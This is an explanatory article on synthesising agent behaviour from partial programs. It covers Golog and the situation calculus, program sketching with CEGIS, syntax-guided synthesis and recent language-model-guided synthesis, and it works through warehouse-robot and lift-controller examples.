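# Synthesising Agent Behaviour from Partial Programs: Sketches, Golog and Hierarchical Task Networks

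## What is a partial program, and what must the computer fill in?

A partial program specifies some of an agent's behaviour and marks the choices it leaves open. A person writes the part they know how to write, and a computer works out the rest by search, planning or learning. The agent can be anything whose actions change its environment, such as a robot, a lift controller or a piece of software. A completion of the program is any way of settling every open choice.

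Writing a partial program is a compromise between planning and ordinary programming. In planning, a person states only a goal and the computer searches for actions that reach it, but the number of possible action sequences multiplies with each step and the search can become infeasible. In ordinary programming, a person writes every step, so the computer doesn't need to search, but the program fails in cases its author did not foresee. In 1997, Levesque, Reiter and colleagues proposed Golog, a language for programming robots on top of a logical model of their actions. They wanted a middle ground between deducing a plan from scratch and programming "in which every little step must be specified", a passage that De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues quote in the opening lines of *Reactive Synthesis for Golog Specifications in the Propositional Situation Calculus*. The motive, as Lespérance (2024)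 explains in *High-level Programming in the Situation Calculus*, is that finding a plan can be very hard, but people can often sketch what a good one might look like.

A program's author chooses where it falls between the two extremes. In *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque (2000) point out that a program with almost no open choices needs very little search, and that the task becomes more like planning as the author adds more of them. At the planning extreme, the program "do any actions, then check the goal" is a planning problem written as a program.

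### A warehouse, and the terms it needs

*LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2024) used a warehouse robot as a test case, which De Giacomo and colleagues later simplified. In the simplified version, each of the shelves s1 to sn holds one box, b1 to bn. The robot starts at a home shelf, s0, with an empty hand, and has to bring every box there. It can move between shelves, pick up a box, wrap it and drop it. A dropped box may break unless it is wrapped. The goal formula in the paper covers only where the boxes end up, but the paper describes wrapping as guaranteeing a successful delivery, so the natural goal is that every box is at s0 and unbroken.

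A fluent is a fact that actions can change, such as "the robot is at s2" or "b1 is wrapped". A state is defined by which fluents are true and which are false at one moment. An action theory is a formal model of when each action is possible and what it changes. Here is a possible action theory for the warehouse, in words.

| Action | Possible when | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| move to s | the robot is at another shelf | the robot, and any box in its hand, is now at s |
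| pick up b | the hand is empty and b is at the robot's shelf | the robot holds b |
| wrap b | the robot holds b | b is wrapped |
| drop b | the robot holds b | b is at the robot's shelf and the hand is empty; if b is unwrapped, it may now be broken |

Everything the computer works out depends on this table being right. If one wrapped box in fifty breaks in the real warehouse, a synthesiser that uses the table will still treat wrapping as perfectly safe.

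A plan is a fixed sequence of actions. A strategy is more general because it gives the agent's next action for every history it may meet. In *The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus*, De Giacomo and Lespérance note that a strategy may prescribe different actions in the same state, depending on how the agent got there. The warehouse needs only a plan that wraps every box, because wrapping removes the only source of chance. In a second test domain that De Giacomo and colleagues use, a robot takes blocks off a tower and its grip may fail, at most once per block. The robot has to find out whether it is holding anything before it goes on, so no fixed sequence works both when the grip holds and when it fails.

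A trace is the record of actions and states in one execution. A specification defines which traces count as success. The simplest kind constrains only the last state ("every box is home and unbroken"), but a specification can also constrain what happens along the way. Hofmann and Claßen write theirs in LTLf, a logic of finite traces with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". Their specification for a dishwashing robot requires that from some point on no room contains a dirty dish. A specification is realisable if some strategy satisfies it whatever the environment does. The warehouse goal is realisable only because the robot can wrap. Without that action, the robot may still succeed, but it cannot guarantee success.

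### Angelic and demonic choice

Suppose the robot has just picked up box b1 and can either wrap it or leave it unwrapped. This is an angelic choice, meaning that the synthesiser or the agent may pick an option that leads to success, so only one option needs to work.

Now suppose the robot drops b1 unwrapped. The box may or may not break, and the agent cannot control which. This is a demonic choice, meaning that the environment makes it and the synthesiser treats the environment as an adversary. Every outcome must be acceptable or at least leave the agent a way to recover.

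In logical terms, an angelic choice is a "there exists" and a demonic choice is a "for all". A strategy that guarantees success alternates between them: there is an action such that, for every reaction of the environment, there is a next action, and so on until the agent reaches the goal. De Giacomo and Lespérance, who say "devilish" for demonic, argue that earlier formalisms did not clearly separate the two. For example, some modelled a coin flip as two separate actions, one for heads and one for tails. A search that can choose either action will select whichever outcome leads to the goal. In the warehouse, the same mistake would produce a plan in which the robot drops every box unwrapped, because the search can select the outcome in which none of them breaks.

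Treating the warehouse floor as an opponent trying to break the boxes is pessimistic, but it gives a guarantee that needs no probabilities. The drawbacks are that it rejects a strategy that would fail once in a million runs along with one that fails every time, and that it offers nothing where no guarantee exists. There are weaker standards. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, a 2025 paper, calls a strategy cooperative if it reaches the goal against at least one possible behaviour of the environment. Carrying all the boxes home unwrapped is cooperative in this sense, because they might all arrive intact.

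### The task at three levels of guidance

De Giacomo and colleagues wrote the warehouse task in three forms, to see what difference the amount of guidance makes. The most open form allows any actions at all until the goal holds:

```
repeat any number of times:
    choose any action that is possible now
check: every box is home and unbroken
```

The middle form is built from a subtask that delivers one box, and leaves the order of deliveries open:

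```
repeat any number of times:
    choose a box b
    deliver(b)
check: every box is home and unbroken
```

The most guided form also fixes the order:

```
deliver(b1)
deliver(b2)
...
deliver(bn)
check: every box is home and unbroken
```

The paper gives these templates in outline. A natural body for the subtask, which leaves the wrapping as a choice point (a place where more than one continuation is allowed), is:

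```
deliver(b):
    move to the shelf where b started
    pick up b
    choose: wrap b, or leave it unwrapped
    move to the home shelf
    drop b
```

We can measure how much each form leaves to the computer by counting the action sequences it allows. The most open form allows an unlimited number of sequences that bring all the boxes home, because the robot can wander between shelves or put a box down in the wrong place and come back for it later. In the middle form, the robot can deliver each box only once, since after that the box is no longer on its starting shelf. There are n! possible orders and two ways of handling each box, which gives n! × 2ⁿ sequences, or about 3.7 billion for ten boxes. The fixed order leaves 2ⁿ sequences, or 1,024 for ten boxes, and only the one in which the robot wraps everything is sure to work. The synthesiser also coped with the largest warehouses when it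 was given the fixed order.

Guidance removes good behaviour along with bad, because a synthesiser can only work with what the author left in. If the shortest route collects b7 before b2, the fixed order rules it out. Worse, if the author forgets about wrapping and leaves that line out of deliver, neither guided program has any completion that is sure to succeed, while the most open program still has plenty.

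### Permitted, successful and chosen behaviour

A partial program raises three questions that are easily confused: which behaviours its text permits, which of those succeed, and which one the computer picks.

Two small programs from Lespérance show the difference between the first two. Let a, b and c be actions that are always possible. The program "a or b, then c" permits two executions, a followed by c and b followed by c. Now add a final test that some condition P holds, where P is true at the start and only a makes it false. The interpreter can still choose a, but that execution fails the test, so the interpreter backtracks and returns b followed by c. Here the standard of success is a line of the program, as in the warehouse programs above, but it can also be separate from the program. Hofmann and Claßen state it in a separate temporal formula and synthesise a policy (their word for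 a strategy) that has to respect both the program and the formula. One can then change what counts as success without changing the program.

When the environment can respond in more than one way, a "successful" action sequence may be one that can succeed or one that must. The fixed-order program with two boxes permits four action sequences, since the robot either wraps or does not wrap each box. Depending on what breaks, these sequences produce nine different traces, four of which end well, one for each sequence. Every sequence can therefore succeed, but only the one that wraps both boxes is guaranteed to.

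De Giacomo and Lespérance say that a sequence of actions forces an outcome, or "must succeed", only if the agent can always carry it through and the outcome always holds at the end. Their example is an agent on a track, starting at position 0. A forward action moves it one or two positions, and the agent cannot tell which. A back action moves it exactly one position back and is impossible at 0. If the agent completes the sequence forward, back, back, it is certainly at 0. But if the forward action moved it only one position, the second back action is impossible and the agent cannot finish, so the sequence does not force that outcome.

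The basic definitions don't specify which successful behaviour the agent will show. The ConGolog paper defines the execution task as finding a sequence of actions that is a legal execution of the program, so any legal sequence will do. A warehouse robot that tours the shelves for an hour before wrapping and delivering every box still fully meets the goal of the most open program. An author who wants to avoid the delay has to write that into the program.

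Lespérance gives the example of a robot that delivers mail. The program first tries to serve all the clients within a travel distance of zero, and if it cannot, raises the limit by a fixed increment and tries again. The first schedule it finds is within one increment of the shortest, but only if the interpreter tries the smaller limit before the larger one. The logical definition of a choice does not rank the two branches, so the preference for short routes comes partly from the program and partly from the order in which the interpreter searches.

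De Giacomo and Lespérance write two programs for the track agent. The first spells everything out: the agent goes forward until it reaches or passes the destination, then steps back once if it overshot. The second allows any mixture of forward and back actions, and may stop when the agent is at the destination. The same strategy carries out both programs, so someone who watched only the agent could not tell which one it was running or what else that program would have allowed.

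### What fills the gaps

Families of partial programs differ in what they leave open. A program sketch has holes, which are missing pieces of code such as a number or a condition, each with a stated set of possibilities. A solver searches for a way to fill the holes so that the program meets its specification, and the finished program then runs like any other. A Golog program can leave open which action comes next, which object it applies to or how often a loop repeats, and an interpreter settles these by reasoning with the action theory. The original interpreter searches to the end of the program before the agent acts. In *IndiGolog*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues describe a later language for agents that sense their surroundings and plan while they operate.

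In a hierarchical task network, the person supplies compound tasks, such as "deliver b1", and methods, which are recipes for breaking a compound task into smaller tasks. A planner chooses among the methods until only primitive actions remain, which the agent can execute directly. Learned partial programs have choice points much like Golog's, but they don't need an action theory. The agent runs the program many times, collects rewards, and learns which option tends to yield the most reward at each choice point. Because these choices are learned from experience, they lack the guarantee that a synthesiser can derive from a correct model.

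## How does a synthesiser complete a program with holes?

The simplest kind of partial program leaves out only numbers. In Sketch, the language that Solar-Lezama (2013) describes in *Program sketching*, a programmer writes ordinary code and types `??` in place of any integer they don't know. A solver then looks for integers that make the program correct. Sketch is meant for short, intricate routines, such as those in ciphers and low-level systems code, where a programmer often remembers the general trick but not the exact constants or the order of the steps.

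Here is a very small sketch, in words close to the original code:

```
for every input x:
    y = x * ??
    check: y == x + x
```

The last line is an assertion, a condition that must hold whenever the program reaches it. The programmer can also define correct behaviour with a reference implementation, a simple and usually slow version of the same routine. The completed sketch must give the same output as the reference on every input. Either way, the specification is code, so the programmer doesn't need to learn a separate logical notation.

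Integer holes can also stand for choices between pieces of code. For example, a program can swap two words x and y without a third variable by computing "x xor y" three times and storing the result in either x or y each time. A programmer who has forgotten the order can write each step as "if ?? then store it in x, else store it in y". The solver finds the order y, x, y in less than a second.

In Sketch, generators are shorthand for choices like this. A generator describes the set of code fragments that may fill a hole, so `{| x | y |}` means "either x or y". Programmers can define their own generators, including recursive ones that cover every expression up to a given depth. Each call to a generator can get a different completion, whereas all calls to an ordinary procedure with holes share one. Solar-Lezama's *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis* also describes a "reorder" block,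 in which the programmer lists statements and the solver works out their order. The tool translates all of these into integer holes before searching.

### Searching for the constants

Let c be the list of hole values and x an input, and let Q(x, c) be true when the completed program passes every assertion on x. The solver has to establish that

∃c ∀x Q(x, c)

or, in words, that there are hole values which work for every input. The holes are angelic choices and the inputs are demonic ones. Because c comes before x in the formula, the same constants have to work whatever the input turns out to be.

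Trying every combination is hopeless, since some sketches have 2¹²⁸ possible inputs and others have more than 2³⁰⁰ possible completions. Sketch uses counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, which alternates between proposing constants and checking them:

1. Start with a set E that contains one random input.
2. Find hole values c that work for every input in E. If there are none, the sketch has no solution.
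3. Look for any input on which the program with those values fails. If there is none, return the program.
4. Otherwise, add the failing input (the counterexample) to E and go back to step 2.

This is easier than the original problem because each search has only one kind of unknown, the constants in step 2 and the inputs in step 3. Sketch translates both searches into Boolean formulas and passes them to a SAT solver, which either finds values that make a formula true or shows that there are none.

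In the doubling sketch, suppose the first input is x = 0. Every constant passes, because 0 × c always equals 0 + 0, so the solver might propose 7. The verifier then finds a counterexample such as x = 3, where the program computes 21 instead of 6. This counterexample rules out every constant except 2, because the next constant must satisfy 3c = 6. The verifier accepts 2 because 2x equals x + x for every input.

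A more realistic task is to find the rightmost 0 in a binary word and return a word with a single 1 in that position. For 01010011, the answer is 00000100. The reference implementation scans the bits one at a time. A faster method uses the fact that adding 1 to a number turns the ones at its right-hand end into zeros and the next zero into a one. A programmer who remembers only that the method involves an addition, a negation and a bitwise "and" can write:

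```
~(x + ??) & (x + ??)
```

Here `~` flips every bit, and `&` keeps a 1 only where both sides have one. With 32-bit words there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of constants, but Sketch finds the pair 0 and 1 in less than a second. Here is the check on 01010011:

| Expression | Value |
| --- | --- |
| x | 01010011 |
| ~(x + 0) | 10101100 |
| x + 1 | 01010100 |
| ~(x + 0) & (x + 1) | 00000100 |

One test isn't enough, because the pair 2 and 1 gives the right answer on 00000000 but wrongly returns all zeros on 01010011, which is therefore a counterexample. The same sketch can find the rightmost 1 if the programmer changes the reference implementation. The constants are then −1 (a word of all ones) and 0.

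### Why a few inputs are usually enough

CEGIS relies on what Solar-Lezama calls the bounded observation hypothesis, which says that for most sketches there is a small set of inputs such that any completion that works on all of them works on every input. For example, a routine that removes an element from a doubly linked list has to handle the ordinary case in the middle of the list and a few special cases, such as the head, the tail and a list with one element. A completion that handles all of these is probably correct on every input.

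In Solar-Lezama's tests on 30 problems, the number of iterations grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of distinct completions. On the fitted line, 2⁵⁰⁰ completions would need only about 35 iterations. The fit is loose (R² is about 0.67), but logarithmic growth is what we'd expect if each counterexample removes a sizeable fraction of the remaining candidates. General-purpose solvers for "there exists, for all" formulas did worse than Sketch on a smaller test of four problems. One competition winner solved only the easiest problem, taking 94 seconds where Sketch took 0.1. Another was about as fast as Sketch on the two easier problems but ran out of memory on the other two.

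The hypothesis fails when each input gives information about only a small part of the program. One benchmark adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table whose entries are all holes. Each input tests a single entry, so CEGIS needs as many iterations as there are inputs.

The sketch of AES, a standard encryption cipher, lies between these cases. Fast versions of AES replace most of the arithmetic in each round with table lookups, and the sketch leaves blank the tables' 1,024 constants of 32 bits each. Solar-Lezama reports that the solver derived them after 655 candidates in his detailed case study, and about 600 in his introduction. That is a lot for Sketch, because each input helps to fill only a few entries, but it is far fewer than the 2¹²⁸ possible input blocks. Proposing candidates took 13 minutes and checking them took 66. The finished cipher ran less than 10% slower than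 OpenSSL's hand-optimised version.

### Syntax-guided synthesis

A hole can stand for a whole expression as well as for a number. Alur, Bodik and colleagues, in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, define a general problem that covers sketching and several related methods. It has four parts:

- a background theory, such as integer arithmetic, which fixes what the symbols mean
- an unknown function f, with the types of its inputs and output
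- a formula φ that f must satisfy for all inputs
- a grammar, which defines the set L of expressions allowed as the body of f

The task is to find an expression e in L such that φ is valid in the theory once e replaces f. A sketch fits this form if its fixed code and assertions become part of φ, each hole becomes an unknown function, and the grammar defines what the hole may contain.

Alur and colleagues illustrate this with the maximum of two integers. The formula requires the result to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The grammar allows x, y, 0, 1, addition, subtraction, comparisons and if-then-else. One way to search is to generate expressions from smallest to largest, skip any that fail on a stored counterexample, and send the rest to the verifier. Here is what the verifier received:

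| Candidate | Counterexample | Candidate's result | Correct maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | x = 0, y = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y | x = 1, y = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y else x | none | always correct | |

The search generated about 200 expressions, but only these five needed a full check. It also saved work when two expressions gave the same values on all the stored inputs, by keeping only one of them for building larger expressions.

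CEGIS can also propose candidates in other ways. Alur and colleagues tried a constraint solver and a random search that mutates one candidate at a time, favouring changes that make it pass more of the stored examples. Enumeration was usually the fastest of the three. The prototype constraint solver failed to finish on 29 of 57 bit-manipulation problems, whereas Sketch, which also uses constraints but with a carefully tuned encoding, solved all but 11.

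The choice of grammar can also determine whether a solution exists. No linear expression, such as 2x + y + 1, computes the maximum of x and y, so a grammar of linear expressions without if-then-else contains no solution.

### Bounded guarantees and fixed values

Sketch guarantees that a completed program is correct on only the inputs that the verifier covers. For routines on 32-bit words, the verifier can cover every input. For most of the integer benchmarks, Solar-Lezama checked only inputs from 0 to 8. The programs that passed were also correct for larger integers, but someone had to examine them by hand to confirm it.

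For agents, a bigger problem is that each `??` receives one fixed value. In game terms, the player who fills the holes can base each choice only on the current location in the program, not on the current state. One fixed value is enough for the warehouse robot's choice between wrapping a box and leaving it unwrapped, because wrapping is always safe. But the robot that takes blocks off a tower with an unreliable grip should lift the block if its first attempt to grip worked and grip again if it didn't, so no fixed value is correct in both cases.

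The author can get round this by moving the hole into the condition:

```
grip the block
if {| holding the block | at the tower |}:
    lift it
else:
    grip again
```

The solver fills the hole with "holding the block". The text of the condition is now fixed, but whether it is true depends on what has just happened, so the robot can lift in one run and grip again in the next. Syntax-guided synthesis generalises this, since it can fill a hole with a function of the program's variables.

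The completed program can still respond only to facts that the author made available. If the author lists "at the tower" but forgets "holding the block", the sketch has no solution. Solar-Lezama says that forgetting an option is a common mistake and that an unsolvable sketch can be harder to debug than an ordinary program.

### Language models as a source of completions

A language model trained on code can propose a whole completion at once, though the completion may be wrong. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) compared two models with the leading symbolic tool in each of four areas. They queried GPT-5 once per problem. They queried Qwen, an open model with 32 billion parameters, repeatedly until it succeeded or ran out of time (10 or 15 minutes, depending on the area). A verifier checked every answer.

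| Task | Problems | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax-guided synthesis | 148 | 137 | 143 | 96 |
| Sketches of distributed protocols | 171 | 140 | 136 | 102 |
| Sketches of recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Controllers that respond to a stream of inputs | 433 | 396 | 229 | 50 |

The controller problems have no sketch, and each model's score is for the better of two output formats. The symbolic tool's 396 includes 42 solutions that the separate checker did not finish verifying. Even so, the gap is much wider than in the other three areas. The controller problems are also the most like an agent's, since the program has to keep reacting to inputs it doesn't control.

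GPT-5's scores probably understate what language models can do now, since GPT-5 is a 2025 model and had only one attempt at each problem. Qwen had many attempts but often repeated its mistakes because it never received a counterexample. Only 7,326 of its 16,824 answers on the protocol sketches were distinct.

The protocol results also suggest that a grammar can make the task harder for a language model. A grammar reduces the number of candidates a symbolic tool has to try, but it gave Qwen another rule to follow, and about 5,000 of its answers broke that rule. When Egolf and colleagues dropped the grammar, Qwen's score rose from 102 to 133 and GPT-5's rose from 136 to 149, putting GPT-5 ahead of the symbolic tool's 140. However, the models were then solving an easier problem, and a user who needs the grammar would have to reject some of their solutions. The models didn't have to follow the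 sketch in the recursive-function tests either. Those problems come from *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (2026), which uses a grammar to define what each hole can contain.

Some researchers let a language model fill the holes but restrict or check what it writes. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes a method that blocks, as the model writes, any token the hole's grammar forbids. In *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026), a coding agent replaces the solver and works on a whole software repository. The method records each accepted counterexample with the rule that a repair must preserve and a known bad repair that the checks must reject. *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Writing Alloy Formulas* (2025) covers sketches in Alloy, a language for specifying software. The model works from the sketch and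 a plain-English description, so the user doesn't have to write test cases.

Others keep the symbolic search and use a language model to guide where it looks first. Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026), in *Narcissus*, ask a model for a few programs before the search begins. Their tool replaces any part of a proposal that breaks the grammar with a hole of the right type and keeps the rest. The search then favours grammar rules that the proposals used in similar contexts. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles, this solved 40% of the tasks, compared with 13% for the model's proposals alone. Every grammar rule keeps a positive score, so bad proposals should only delay the search. But one version keeps only its best-scoring candidates, and Hinnerichs and colleagues acknowledge that misleading early guidance can make it lose the solution.

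Egolf and Tripakis (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance*, use a language model throughout the search. At each step, their tool converts the model's probabilities for the next token into probabilities for the grammar rules that could come next. It also tests unfinished programs against stored counterexamples. For example, if a function should insert x into a list but the program so far begins "if the list is empty, return the empty list", the result for an empty list won't contain x, whatever comes after that. The tool can therefore discard every completion of this fragment at once.

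They tested the method on 32 tasks with a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The model solved none of them alone and 3 when its output was forced to follow the grammar. The best symbolic search without a language model solved 22, and the combined method solved 30. (Qwen's 39 out of 42 in the earlier comparison was on different tasks.) The tool searches for counterexamples and then attempts a proof, so a program that survives the search could still be wrong if the proof attempt fails. Egolf and Tripakis obtained proofs for all 30 programs, 17 automatically and 13 by hand.

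## What does a Golog program say, and how is it run?

A solver fills the holes in a sketch once, before the finished program runs, whereas the Golog interpreter makes a program's open choices when someone wants to run it, based on the agent's current circumstances. The interpreter must predict what each action would change, so every Golog program needs an action theory. *Golog* (Levesque, Reiter and colleagues, 1997) describes an interpreter that tracks the state of the world using axioms the programmer supplies. A program can therefore compare several courses of action before committing to one.

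### Situations, actions and axioms

Golog's action theories use the situation calculus, a logical language for worlds in which every change results from a named action. A situation is a history, meaning the sequence of actions performed so far. Papers usually write s for a situation and S₀ for the initial one, but the warehouse shelves already have those names, so the formulas below use h and h₀. The term do(a, h) stands for the situation that results from doing action a in h. For example,

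do(pickup(b1), do(move(s1), h₀))

is the history in which the robot moved to shelf s1 and then picked up box b1. If the robot goes to s1 and straight back, the warehouse looks exactly as it did before, but the situation is different because the history is two actions longer.

Each fluent has a situation as its last argument, so Holding(b1, h) is true if the robot holds b1 in h. Poss(a, h) is true if action a is possible in h. The preconditions of "pick up" and "drop" are:

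```
Poss(pickup(b), h) ≡ ¬∃c Holding(c, h) ∧ ∃x (RobotAt(x, h) ∧ BoxAt(b, x, h))
Poss(drop(b), h)   ≡ Holding(b, h)
```

The symbol ≡ means "exactly when", ¬ means "not", ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and". The formulas state the same conditions as the warehouse's table of actions.

Effects are harder to write down. Basic actions in the situation calculus have one outcome each (later versions of Golog relax this), so suppose for now that an unwrapped box always breaks when the robot drops it. An axiom that states only this effect doesn't imply that dropping b1 leaves b2 intact, or that the robot stays where it is. The frame problem is that stating such non-effects takes many extra axioms, around 2 × A × F according to De Giacomo and colleagues, where A is the number of actions and F the number of fluents. With four actions and five fluents, the warehouse would need about 40.

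Raymond Reiter, one of Golog's designers, solved it by collecting everything that can change a fluent into a single successor state axiom. For the two fluents that "pick up" and "drop" affect, these are:

```
Holding(b, do(a, h)) ≡ a = pickup(b) ∨ (Holding(b, h) ∧ a ≠ drop(b))
Broken(b, do(a, h))  ≡ (a = drop(b) ∧ ¬Wrapped(b, h)) ∨ Broken(b, h)
```

The robot holds b after an action if it has just picked b up, or if it already held b and didn't drop it. A box is broken if the robot has just dropped it unwrapped, or if it was already broken. The warehouse needs only five such axioms, one for each fluent. They work because whoever writes them assumes that each axiom covers every possible cause of change to its fluent. If someone could repair a box, the second axiom would need another clause.

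### Reasoning backwards through a history

The interpreter constantly has to work out whether some condition would hold after a sequence of actions. One method is regression, which starts with the condition and rewrites it backwards, one action at a time, using the successor state axioms. Suppose the robot moves to s1, picks up b1, wraps it, moves home and drops it. Here is how regression works out whether b1 ends up broken:

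| Point in the history | b1 ends up broken exactly when, at this point, |
| --- | --- |
| after drop(b1) | b1 is broken |
| before drop(b1) | b1 is unwrapped or already broken |
| before move(s0) | b1 is unwrapped or already broken |
| before wrap(b1) | b1 is already broken |
| before pickup(b1) | b1 is already broken |
| before move(s1) | b1 is already broken |

We can now tell whether b1 is broken at the end of the delivery by checking whether it was already broken in the initial situation. It was intact, so the answer is no. If we remove the wrapping step, we have to check whether b1 was "unwrapped or already broken" in the initial situation. It was unwrapped, so the box breaks.

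Levesque and Lakemeyer (2007), in *Cognitive Robotics*, point out that this is a poor way for a robot to stay up to date once it has performed millions of actions. The alternative is progression, which updates the description of the world after every action. Progression discards information about the past, and for some action theories no first-order formula can describe the updated world. Many applications avoid the second problem by assuming complete knowledge of the initial situation and treating any unlisted fact as false. Checking a condition is then about as simple as querying a database, but a robot rarely knows that much about its surroundings.

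### The constructs of Golog

In the list below, δ stands for any program and φ for any condition on the fluents.

- `a` is a primitive action. The agent does it if it is possible.
- `φ?` is a test. Execution continues only if φ is true at that point.
- `δ₁ ; δ₂` is a sequence, with δ₁ first and then δ₂.
- `δ₁ | δ₂` is a choice between two programs.
- `π x. δ` is a choice of object. The interpreter picks a value for x and runs δ with it.
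- `δ*` is iteration. The interpreter runs δ any number of times, including zero.
- `proc P(x) δ end` defines a procedure, which can call other procedures or itself.

The two choices and the iteration are choice points, and all three are angelic. The familiar "if" and "while" are combinations of these constructs:

```
if φ then δ₁ else δ₂  =  (φ? ; δ₁) | (¬φ? ; δ₂)
while φ do δ          =  (φ? ; δ)* ; ¬φ?
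```

Although the "if" is written as a choice, only one of its tests can pass. In the loop, the first test prevents another round once φ is false, and the last test prevents the program from leaving while φ is true.

The warehouse program that leaves the order of deliveries open now looks like this:

```
proc deliver(b)
    π x. [ BoxAt(b, x)? ; move(x) ] ;
    pickup(b) ;
    ( True? | wrap(b) ) ;
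    move(s0) ;
    drop(b)
end

( π b. deliver(b) )* ;
( every box is at s0 and unbroken )?
```

The test `True?` always passes and changes nothing, so it stands for leaving the box unwrapped. The test `BoxAt(b, x)?` restricts x to the shelf where b is.

### Steps and complete executions

The original definition of Golog uses a relation Do(δ, h, h′), which holds when program δ can start in situation h and finish in situation h′. For a primitive action a, this means a is possible in h and h′ is do(a, h). For a test φ?, it means φ is true in h and h′ equals h. For a sequence δ₁; δ₂, it means δ₁ can get from h to some situation from which δ₂ can reach h′. A choice between programs becomes "or", and a choice of object becomes "there exists". Iteration requires second-order logic, because no first-order formula can express "any finite number of times".

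To run δ, the interpreter looks for a sequence of actions such that

Axioms ⊨ Do(δ, h₀, do([a₁, …, aₖ], h₀))

where ⊨ means "logically imply". Running a program is therefore a matter of proving a theorem, and because a situation is a history, the final situation in the proof contains the list of actions to carry out. The lift controller that Reiter wrote as *A Simple Elevator Controller in Golog (for SWI Prolog)* works exactly like this. The user types `do(control, s0, S)`, and Prolog looks for a value of S.

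Lespérance works through an example of such a controller, in which the lift starts at floor 4 with calls waiting at floors 3 and 5. The program serves the nearest call until none is left, then parks the lift at floor 0. Both calls are one floor away, so the interpreter may start with either. Lespérance shows an answer with ten actions: the lift goes down to 3, turns off the call button, opens its door and closes it, goes up to 5 and does the same there, then goes down to 0 and opens its door.

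ConGolog replaced the original definition with one based on single steps, which makes it easier to interleave several processes and to describe programs that never finish. Trans(δ, h, δ′, h′) holds if one step of δ in h can lead to h′, with δ′ still to run. Final(δ, h) holds if δ may stop in h.

| Program | Steps it can take (Trans) | When it may stop (Final) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| primitive action | do the action, if possible | never |
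| test | pass, if the condition is true; the situation stays the same | never |
| δ₁ then δ₂ | a step of δ₁, or a step of δ₂ if δ₁ may stop | when both may stop |
| choice between δ₁ and δ₂ | a step of either | when either may stop |
| choice of object x in δ | a step of δ for some value of x | when δ may stop for some value of x |
| iteration of δ | a step of δ, followed by the rest of δ and further iterations | always |

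Neither an action nor a test may stop, because it must happen before the program can move past it. Once it has happened, only the empty program remains, which may stop but cannot take a step. Do(δ, h, h′) now means that some number of steps leads from δ in h to a program that may stop in h′. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the original for every Golog program.

Here is a short program to trace. In situation h, the robot is at the home shelf and holds b1, which is intact and unwrapped.

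```
( True? | wrap(b1) ) ; drop(b1) ; ¬Broken(b1)?
```

| | If the interpreter picks `True?` | If it picks `wrap(b1)` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | the test passes and the situation is still h | the robot wraps b1 |
| Step 2 | the robot drops b1, which breaks | the robot drops b1, which stays intact |
| Step 3 | b1 is broken, so the last test cannot pass | the last test passes |
| Final? | no, a test remains | yes, nothing remains |

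Do therefore relates h to only one final situation, do(drop(b1), do(wrap(b1), h)). If an interpreter tries `True?` first, it reaches the test that fails, backtracks to the choice and wraps the box instead.

### Controlling the search by controlling the choices

Golog's designers argued that authors control the amount of search by controlling the amount of choice. In Golog, the most open kind of program, which allows any actions until a goal φ holds, is `while ¬φ do π a. a`. Levesque and Lakemeyer show how an author can narrow it by filtering the actions:

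```
while ¬φ do π a. [ Acceptable(a)? ; a ]
```

In the warehouse, an author could define Acceptable to rule out dropping a box anywhere except the home shelf. They could also write most of the task as a fixed script and leave one small planning problem in the middle.

The number of choice points in a program's text is only a rough guide to the amount of search. Lespérance's lift program has a procedure that reads "already at floor n, or go up to n, or go down to n". Only one of these three options is ever available, because the lift can go up only to a higher floor and down only to a lower one. The interpreter therefore finds it immediately.

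The position of a choice also matters. De Giacomo and Levesque, in *An Incremental Interpreter for High-Level Programs with Sensing*, consider the program

```
(a | b) ; δ ; p?
```

where δ is very long and contains no choices at all. There are only two possible executions. But Golog's original interpreter works offline, so it needs a complete execution before the agent can act, and it has to reason through all of δ to find out whether a or b leads to p. One choice at the beginning of a long program can keep a robot standing still for an unacceptably long time.

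The program's author often knows a simple test `r` that identifies a good first action. Inserting `r?` after the choice doesn't remove the delay, because an offline interpreter must still confirm that `p` holds at the end and backtrack if it doesn't.

### Committing one step at a time

IndiGolog runs programs online. The interpreter finds one step that Trans allows, the agent carries it out immediately, and the interpreter continues from the new situation with the rest of the program. The agent no longer has to wait for the interpreter to find a complete sequence of actions before carrying out the first.

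The disadvantage is that an online interpreter cannot undo an action the agent has performed. In the traced program, it may pick `True?`, which is a legal step by itself. The robot then drops the box, which breaks, and the program cannot get past its last test. An offline interpreter can make the same choice without harm, because it only reasons about the actions and no real box breaks.

IndiGolog's search operator, Σ, lets the author decide where to look ahead. Its definition is

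Trans(Σ(δ), h, Σ(δ′), h′) ≡ Trans(δ, h, δ′, h′) ∧ ∃h\* Do(δ′, h′, h\*)

In words, Σ(δ) can take a step only if δ can take it and the rest of δ can then finish. The remaining program stays inside Σ, so the same condition applies to every later step. De Giacomo and Levesque's example can now run in three ways:

```
Σ[ (a | b) ; δ ; p? ]         look ahead to the end
Σ[ (a | b) ; r? ] ; δ ; p?    look ahead only as far as r
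(a | b) ; δ ; p?              don't look ahead
```

The first version is as careful and as slow as offline execution. The last is fast but picks a or b arbitrarily. The middle version picks an action that makes r true and commits to it. If p turns out to be false even though r was true, the program fails. De Giacomo and Levesque hold the programmer responsible for choosing a suitable r.

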